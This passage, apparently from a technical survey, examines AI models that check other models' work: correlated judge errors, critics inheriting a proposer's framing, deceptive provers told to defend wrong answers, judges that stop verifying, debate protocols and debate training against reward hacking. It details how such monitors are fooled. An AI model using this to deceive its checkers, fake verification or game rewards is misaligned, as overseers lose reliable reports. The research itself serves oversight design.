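Sometimes the review visibly contradicts the verdict, so no experiment is needed to find the conflict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model grades with expert grades on students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the model named the student's key error and still gave too many points. It suggests that the model had more trouble applying the marking scheme than detecting errors. Similarly, some graders in the VAIR study noticed shuffled steps but gave full marks. For a user who sees only the verdict, the effect is the same as if the model had missed the error.

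Another model can search for such contradictions using little compute. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes instructions for an auditor that reads a judge's explanation and verdict on one item of a marking scheme and decides whether they are consistent. A negative verdict is consistent if the explanation identifies at least one requirement the work fails to meet, while a positive one is consistent only if the explanation supports every required part. The auditor must also mark an explanation as inconsistent if it is too vague to support the verdict.

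An explanation can satisfy these rules and still be false. For example, "Half of 90 is 40, so step 1 fails" is consistent with a rejection. But the rules are stricter about acceptances than DeepSeek's meta-verifier is, because a bare statement that all the steps are correct would not pass. The second agent would have to give specific support for each step, and a meta-verifier could then test those claims one at a time, as it tests reported faults. However, a second agent that had only compared final answers could still write that support afterwards, and if the steps are valid, all of it might be true.

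## How the first agent's work can sway the second

A second agent can check every step of a chain of reasoning and still miss an error that a different reader would catch. On the club problem, for example, it might accept the chain that correctly derives 60 juniors, even though the question asked for the number of seniors.

The two agents may share a blind spot. Developers train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the second agent might also have answered 60 if someone had given it the question directly. Or it might have read the question correctly on its own, but adopted the first agent's framing because it read that agent's reasoning before making its own judgment. An operator can look for the difference by first giving the second agent only the question. A different checker may help with a shared blind spot, but to address framing, the operator needs to change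 what the checker reads and when. Both problems can occur without intent to deceive, though agents could also deliberately collude to get bad work accepted.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose an operator adds another checker, and each of the two misses a fault with probability p. Write r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. For two events with the same probability, the definition of correlation is r = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Rearranged, it gives the probability that both checkers miss a fault:

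P(both) = p² + r p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of faults (p = 0.10), the chance that both miss a given fault is 1% when their misses are independent (r = 0) and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The extra checker therefore cuts missed faults by a factor of ten in the first case, but by less than half in the second. Dividing the chance that both miss by p gives the chance that one checker misses a fault the other has missed, p + r(1 − p), which is 10% at r = 0 and 55% at r = 0.5.

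### Adding checkers until failures are rare

Twelve independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would all miss the same fault only once in a trillion times. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a system that aims for failure rates this low. A model generates an output and n checkers vote on it. If at least k approve, the system releases the output, and otherwise the model tries again. If each checker approves a bad output with probability a, a bad output passes with probability:

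P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive p for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, but after a scripted user insisted on 5, the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers approved 20.6% of the time when the answer was wrong and 72.9% when it was right. From these rates, Watts and Sokol estimated that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as using no checkers.

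The system then ran with six checkers until it had released 1,000 answers, and 15.6% were wrong. In another test, a chatbot had to keep a password secret, and checking reduced the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. The paper states that both tests required four approvals, but its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three.

The formula requires the checks of an output to be independent of each other. Running the same model again with random sampling meets this requirement, but the one-in-a-trillion estimate also assumes that all bad outputs are equally easy to catch. If checkers usually approve one particular bad output, most of the extra checks will approve it too. The proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare therefore needs another condition: the output with the highest approval rate must be safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number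 of possible outputs is enormous. They also estimate more cautiously, letting approval rates vary between outputs, that reaching one failure in a trillion in the algebra test would cost 109 times as much as no checking.

A small blind spot is enough to break the condition. Suppose a model produces three kinds of output:

| Output | Share of outputs | Chance that a checker approves it |
|---|---|---|
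| Good | 80% | 90% |
| Bad, ordinary | 19% | 20% |
| Bad, in a blind spot | 1% | 95% |

With a great many checkers and a threshold of 80% approval, nearly all the good outputs pass, and so do nearly all the bad ones in the blind spot. About 1.2% of released outputs are bad (0.01/0.81), and adding more checkers won't lower that share. Raising the threshold above 90% makes it worse, because only the blind-spot outputs pass. A pilot with 50 outputs, the number used for the password test, would contain no blind-spot outputs about 60% of the time.

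The repeated reviews in *AdvancedMathBench* had a similar limit. Using different models as checkers can help overcome this limit only if the models make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The most relevant measurements concern faults that several checkers miss together. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Three small open models from different companies then judged the statements without consulting any source. The average correlation between their misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. At a correlation of 0.40, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 4.6% of them.

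Zhou and Lin also did an analysis limited to false statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had recognized as false. All three judges accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, about 3 times the rate that independent errors would produce. They all accepted 3.1% of those with changed names, which was 18 times the independent rate. A system that asks for further checks only when judges disagree would accept all of these statements. The problem persisted with larger models. A panel of models with up to 72 billion parameters each unanimously accepted 21 of 190 scientific claims that the evidence contradicted.

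Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives this effective number of votes:

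n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the panel's average to 0.46.

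Many of the items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" judgment was sometimes just a minority opinion. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only about 2.7 effective votes. On a separate test in which they chose the better of two responses, they provided about 2.0.

Other kinds of question show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

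However, the effective number of votes does not capture everything that affects a panel's accuracy. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one member of a seven-model panel with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, although its effective number of votes did not measurably change. All the gains came on questions where one vote could decide the outcome. One vote based on a different kind of evidence can therefore help, but it cannot outvote the other members if they are all wrong.

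### Judges that favor similar models

If a checker works by solving the problem again, it will approve wrong answers that match its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' errors match, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models made by the same company.

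Kim and colleagues then used strong models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each strong model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that judges favor models like themselves.

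*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this favoritism directly on questions about medical images. Six models each checked wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models', after statistical adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

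This is a good reason not to use the same model for both agents. But models from different companies also make correlated errors, so using a competitor's model for one of the agents removes only part of the problem.

### A weaker judge reads a stronger model's work

Reading another agent's argument can affect a checker in ways that shared errors do not explain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this with three roles. The first agent, called the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer. The second agent, called the critic, is another copy of the same model. It reads the answer and says whether it agrees. A weaker model, the judge, then uses what both have written to decide whether the answer is correct. The critic is free to agree, whereas many debate protocols require the two sides to disagree.

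The researchers varied what the judge saw besides the problem:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and two rounds of defense by the proposer, a format they call consultancy;
- the answer and the critic's opening assessment;
- the answer and a full debate, with two rounds of argument from both sides.

They used 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

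The main score, macro-F1, is the simple average of two F1 values, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's labels for that group that are correct, and recall, the share of the group that the judge found.

The table shows how much the score changed between consultancy and debate, and how often judges did their own checking in samples of their correct verdicts. Each range covers two formats.

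| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, critic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
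| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant. Where debate helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment, and further rounds added almost nothing. On the programming problems, using a second independent proposer with its own answer and defense instead of a critic brought no significant gain for one pairing and lowered the score for the other.

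Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it recognizes right and wrong answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two.

In the gpt-oss result, the judge did much less checking once a critic was present, but its error rate stayed between 16.7% and 18.1% in all four formats. The critic was about as accurate as the judge, so the judge lost little accuracy by relying on it. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the judge had largely stopped checking for itself.

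### Accepting the first agent's framing

To find out how judges and critics reached their verdicts, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the transcripts and classify the reasoning. These are the main classes:

- **Verification:** the judge or critic does its own work. It might derive the puzzle's rule from the examples, trace the program or construct a counterexample.
- **Shortcut:** it relies on what others wrote without doing that work, for instance by restating a debater's claim as if it were a check.
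- **Frame inheritance:** it accepts the proposer's rule, breakdown of the problem or account of what the program should do, then checks the answer against that account instead of the original problem.

A good example of verification comes from a programming problem that asked for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A tree of n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried an input that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

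A judge can take shortcuts even when the critic raises a good objection. In another problem, the correct output for n = 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic raised this case, but the gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that falsely claimed the program handled n = 0 separately, and it approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Frame inheritance is harder for a reader to notice because the judge does check the answer. In one puzzle, the proposer described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge compared the answer with this description row by row and accepted it, although 165 cells were wrong. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the description, but the judge never tested the description against it.

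The paper's counts imply that critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of wrong answers, depending on the pairing. In 85% to 100% of the wrongful endorsements reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing. Judges had done the same in 89% to 100% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle. On programming problems, the two weakest judges instead took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of their wrongful acceptances.

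These figures do not prove that the critic would have found the errors without the proposer's framing. The critic was a copy of the proposer, so it might have come up with the same wrong rule by itself. Because it always saw the answer before it judged, the experiment cannot separate the effect of framing from the effect of a shared blind spot.

The samples are also small. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the puzzles and programming problems involved different models. Each checking rate for the programming pairings is based on 51 to 89 transcripts, with a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The drop for gpt-oss is much larger than that, but some of the other differences are not. Nobody compared the AI reviewer's labels with human ones, and one of the judges was itself a Claude Opus model. A reviewer can also see only the checking that a judge writes down.

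### What to show the second agent

Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence on how reading the first agent's case for its answer affects a judge's verdicts. The table gives the puzzle results as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | What it saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer alone | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer and proposer's defense | 18.3% | 0.8% |
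| Gemini 3 Flash | Full debate | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer and proposer's defense | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

Seeing the proposer's defense led both judges to accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Total errors fell by 5 to 7 points, although hiding the defense could still be better where a false acceptance does much more harm than a false rejection. For Gemini, some of the difference may be due to the answers themselves, which were not always the same in the two runs.

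Withholding the first agent's whole chain of reasoning prevents it from anchoring the second agent, but then the second agent can't check the steps. Watts and Sokol's algebra checkers saw only the question and the final answer, 7, so they could judge only whether that answer was right.

A compromise is to have the second agent commit to a view before it reads the first agent's explanation. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment that supports this. In 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access permissions and the release of AI models, one AI system made a decision without all the evidence the rules required. An AI auditor gave an initial verdict, and in most versions of the experiment the first system could then reply. In 12% of cases, the auditor began with a correct objection but approved the decision after a reply with no new evidence. A reminder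 to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

When the first system could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. That is a small sample, and even if the true rate of wrongful approval were 12%, about 4% of such samples would contain none. The post suggests that an auditor should withdraw an objection only if it receives evidence that answers the objection, or if it explains why the missing evidence is not needed. It also concedes that a new argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

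A step-checking protocol could apply the same idea as follows:

1. The second agent reads only the problem and writes down what it asks, which facts it gives and what a solution must establish.
2. The system locks these notes.
3. The system reveals the chain one step at a time, and the second agent judges each step before it sees the next.
4. The second agent compares the chain's reading of the problem with its notes and explains any difference.

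On the club problem, the second agent would write in its notes that the question asks for seniors, which should expose the chain that derives juniors. Revealing the steps gradually also hides the final answer for as long as possible, which may reduce the bias Sun and colleagues found, in which a right answer leads graders to approve broken reasoning. The second agent should probably not solve the problem in its notes, since its own answer could have the same effect.

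This protocol has drawbacks. The second agent's notes about what a solution must establish could lead it to reject a valid but unexpected approach, as checkers did with unfamiliar algebra. If the system reveals the steps one at a time, the second agent may also reject a mistake that the first agent later corrects. If both agents tend to misread a problem in the same way, the second agent will write that misreading into its notes.

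Outside evidence can help when agents share blind spots about facts. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges trusted reference texts, the panel accepted every true statement and rejected every statement with a changed number or name. The test was easy because the references directly contradicted the changes.

The panel accepted more self-contradictory false statements when it had references, 42 of 300 compared with 4 of 300 without them. Perhaps the judges compared each statement with the reference and paid less attention to whether the statement made sense. If so, a second agent should check facts and logic in separate passes. For the supplier report, it would open the public register and court records itself in one pass, and in another judge whether the recommendation follows from them.

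## Protocols that allow for an agent that breaks the rules

The soundness of an interactive proof holds whatever the prover does, so an operator would not need to confirm that the first agent, acting as prover, followed its protocol. The first agent could guess, bluff or aim its argument at the second agent's weak points, and the second agent would still rarely accept a false claim.

But someone must carry out the checks correctly. An operator who gives this job to a language model no longer needs evidence that the first agent followed its protocol, but needs much better evidence that the second agent did.

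### Repeating a check

Suppose each round of checking passes a false claim with probability at most e, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Then a false claim passes all k rounds with probability at most eᵏ. If e = 0.3, the probability of passing four rounds is at most 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8%. The simplest way to keep earlier rounds from raising the probability above e is to make the rounds independent, but they can depend on each other as long as the limit holds in every round.

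In the 1985 protocol about squares, e is one half because the prover cannot see the coin. Nothing comparable bounds e for a language model that reads an argument and gives a verdict. The model's measured miss rate is an average over the flawed chains in some test, and it may miss a particular flawed chain every time. For that chain e is 1, so eᵏ stays at 1 however many rounds are run. That is probably why 15% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* passed eight reviews by the best verifier.

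### Prover–verifier deliberation

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, borrowed the form of an interactive proof without its guarantees. They gave the two roles to ordinary language models, with no extra training, and had them discuss multiple-choice questions:

1. The prover chooses an answer and writes a one-sentence reason, three to five sub-claims that can each be checked separately, and a short paragraph that connects them.
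2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the one sub-claim it finds most suspicious.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

An answer counts as confirmed only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

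| Prover and verifier | Test | Answers confirmed | Confirmed answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
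| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The last two columns together show that the Gemini pair's answers were nearly always right, whether or not Flash-Lite confirmed them, so the accuracy came mostly from the prover. GPT-5.4-mini confirmed fewer answers, but its confirmation was a much stronger sign that an answer was right.

On the harder exam, the answers Haiku confirmed were right less often than the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could only challenge claims it partly understood, and accepted the ones it could not evaluate at all. Detecting this reversal seems to require an answer key, although they describe it as a warning that needs none. Nobody can compute the last two columns without knowing which answers are right, so an operator who saw only Haiku's verdicts would have had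 no warning.

Sampling the first agent repeatedly is a strong alternative to this protocol. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of these unanimous answers were right. When told to challenge at least once before accepting, Haiku confirmed 65% of answers, of which 89.9% were right. However, the two methods catch different errors. The eight samples agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and Haiku, under the same instructions, withheld confirmation in 8 of those cases.

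All these figures were measured with a prover that sincerely defends its best answer. Sedoc and colleagues state that a strategic prover could defeat the protocol, so it lacks the protection against such provers that makes interactive proofs attractive.

### Separate bounds for weak checks and wrongly executed checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the same three researchers, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, then asked what it would take to recover a guarantee. They analyzed a person who questions a model, but their formulas apply to any checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

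The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the discussion starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, she draws one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a violated requirement. The model's arguments can't change this chance, because the model doesn't control the list, the draw, or the records.

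A false claim can still pass because the check was too weak to catch the fault or because the checker carried it out wrongly. Write q for the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c for the lowest probability that the checker executes it correctly. A false claim certainly fails when the checker does the check properly and the check catches the fault, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most:

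q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The table applies this formula to checks with q = 0.3.

| Chance of correct execution, c | False claim passes one round, at most | False claim passes four rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 65% | 17.9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the second agent is a language model, c covers both its competence and its adherence to the protocol, since skipping a check and writing "pass" counts as failing to execute it. The theorem requires c to hold in every round, after every possible exchange and against every prover, including one whose replies are accurate but arranged to make the check difficult. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence for such a bound.

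For example, suppose that the second agent decides at the start, with equal chances, either to check every round properly or to pretend throughout. A false claim then passes all four rounds with probability 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 1, or about 50%. This is well above the 17.9% in the table, even though the agent executes half of its checks on average. Each pass makes it more likely that the agent is pretending, so the chance of correct execution in the next round falls below one half, and the bound no longer applies.

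The evidence for a claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The checker rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If the bounds are valid, the chance of accepting a false claim stays within δ however the prover adapts its answers, even though the checker can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. If q̄ is 0.37 and δ is 5%, the evidence must reach 20. Three passes bring it to 19.7, so the claim needs four.

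The guarantee for true claims is separate and weakens with each round. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over the rounds, of c and the probability that an honest prover gives an adequate reply. If the prover always replies adequately and c is 90%, the guaranteed chance of acceptance after four rounds is only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Weak checks lower it much further because more of them are needed. For a schedule with 100 requirements, the same c and a δ of 5%, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks. Going through the entire list twice would take 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

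Small checks are more useful when they are much easier than a full one. To check the product of two large matrices, for instance, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues assume that someone who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. Five of the quick tests reduce this to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. The reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has tested whether people perform these checks so well.

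#### Provers told to defend wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the deliberation protocol against a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to argue for a wrong one. They did not tell the verifier, Haiku 4.5, which accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second version, they also instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense and told it that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku then accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%), an increase that could easily be chance.

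These low rates are less reassuring when compared with how often Haiku accepted Sonnet's sincere mistakes. In the paper's own GPQA results for this pair, which differ from those in *Trust but Verify*, Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Sonnet gave in good faith (14.9%). Sincere mistakes probably fall mostly on questions that both models find hard, whereas the deceptive prover had to lie on every question, including many that Haiku could answer by itself. A prover that lied only when the verifier didn't know the answer might succeed far more often. Testing two scripted strategies can show that the verifier is weak, but it can't establish a limit on how often other strategies would succeed.

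### Training agents for the two roles

Some researchers have tried to train a verifier to withstand any prover. Anil and colleagues introduced prover–verifier games in 2021, using small models and small problems. In these games, a prover sends one message and a verifier then decides. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on the same game with several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became more robust to attack. Human raters with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

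Hammond and Adam-Day extended the game to exchanges of many messages and made the rewards resemble the two conditions on an interactive proof. Let E₁ be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and E₀ its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. Each agent tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

- verifier's loss = E₁ + E₀
- prover's loss = E₁ − E₀

The verifier gains only by judging claims correctly, but the prover gains whenever the verifier accepts a claim, true or false. The prover therefore has reason both to explain true claims clearly and to disguise false ones.

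An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither agent has a reason to change. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies with its best response. If the verifier commits first, any trick that fools it counts against its strategy, because the prover's best response will use that trick. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for a problem with a valid proof system, two strategies form such a system exactly when they are an approximate equilibrium of this kind. In the 2021 game, by contrast, being an equilibrium did not guarantee being a valid proof system, or vice versa.

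In their main experiment, GPT-4o acted as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier for Python programs, half of which contained a small planted bug. Training with one prover raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. The researchers also ran each test item 10 times and counted how often the verifier got all 10 runs wrong, as a rough measure of its worst case. Most of the protocols improved on this measure too.

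The theorem concerns the worst possible input, but the training used ordinary examples and favored exchanges in which the verifier happened to be right. Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should take the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

### Rewarding one agent for exposing the other

Debate gives the second agent an incentive to check the first agent's reasoning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides who wins. An agent that skims its opponent's argument and misses a fault gives up a chance to win, so the operator relies less on the agent's obedience and more on its incentive to win.

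The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say can only be tested case by case. They hope that, if the claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth and ordinary training can find this equilibrium.

#### Finding one bad step by halving

The judge does not need to follow the entire argument. Irving and colleagues describe a search that reduces a dispute about a long computation to a dispute about a single step. Their debaters, Alice and Bob, correspond here to the first and second agents.

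Suppose Alice adds up eight invoices for 5, 3, 9, 2, 7, 4, 6 and 8 dollars and claims a total of 45. The true total is 44.

1. Alice must state the running total after four invoices. She says 19, which is right. Bob therefore disputes the second half.
2. Alice must state the total after six invoices. She says 31, but Bob knows that it is 30, so he disputes the fifth and sixth invoices.
3. Alice must state the total after five invoices. She says 26, which is right, so Bob disputes the sixth.
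4. The judge adds 26 and 4, gets 30 instead of 31, and rules against Alice.

Alice cannot hide her error by choosing her midpoints cleverly. If her midpoint is right, the second half contains an error, and if it is wrong, the first half does. Narrowing eight steps down to one takes three halvings, and narrowing down a million takes 20, but the judge checks only one step in either case. The computation must be deterministic, because the debaters could not agree on the right midpoint if chance affected it.

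Irving and colleagues also prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes questions about perfect play in games of limited length. Without an opponent, the same judge could only settle questions whose answers have a short proof. But their result allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and in the example Bob needed some of that power to know that the sixth running total was 30.

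#### Faults that neither agent can locate

Bob loses this advantage if he knows something is wrong but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

In one example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, though it is the product of two secret primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast mathematical test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her assertions is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that common encryption depends on that difficulty. Bob therefore has to guess which range to dispute. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and after d rounds his chance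 of having guessed right every time is about 1 in 10ᵈ, so Alice successfully defends her false claim in almost every debate.

Alice doesn't know where the fault is either, so she can win dishonestly without doing any difficult work. In this example the judge could run the fast test, but most questions don't have one.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by giving up the recursive search. Alice must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, and the person only has to answer a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. But this makes more work for Alice. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

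#### Estimating where the fault might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursive search but does not require Bob to find the fault. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Bob gives a probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different figure for the main claim, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
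4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats with that as the main claim. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In the example about primes, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of the ten assertions is false. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If someone could check that range immediately, she would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To gain on average, she would have to know something about the factor's location that Bob's estimates leave out.

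Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her average reward low unless her answers are right. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor if each claim has few subclaims. The factor includes the term 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This term grows from 512 for three subclaims to about a billion for ten.

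An honest Alice has a harder task, because Bob can express a little doubt about everything. Her guarantee therefore requires a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which had earlier defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

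If 200 of the 300 medical studies in a review find that a drug works, 50 of those 200 must be overturned to reduce the majority to a tie. Each supporting study must therefore have a 25% chance of being overturned before the conclusion is sure to fall, so ρ = 4. A proof with 50 steps is much more fragile. If Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong and assumes that no two errors occur together, the proof has a 50% chance of failing, so ρ = 50. Bob can thus cast serious doubt on a valid proof even though his estimate for any step Alice might challenge is off by only one percentage point.

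The protocol then rejects the valid proof because it cannot distinguish valid but fragile arguments from false ones. Stability also determines how quickly training can work, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ for d rounds. If Alice defends a chain of 1,024 steps by halving it ten times, ρ is 2 at each split and ρᵈ is 1,024, which saves nothing over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserving this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. By that advice, the protocol is poorly suited to the step-by-step chains that second agents usually check.

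### Training with a debate partner

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as the source of reward during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's reward comes from another model's judgment. Reward hacking means learning to earn high reward from the judge without doing the task.

The researchers trained Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the debate version, it also saw a short critique from Bob, a copy of the same model that trained alongside Alice. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. Except in a comparison run, the researchers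 used the answer key only to measure results.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

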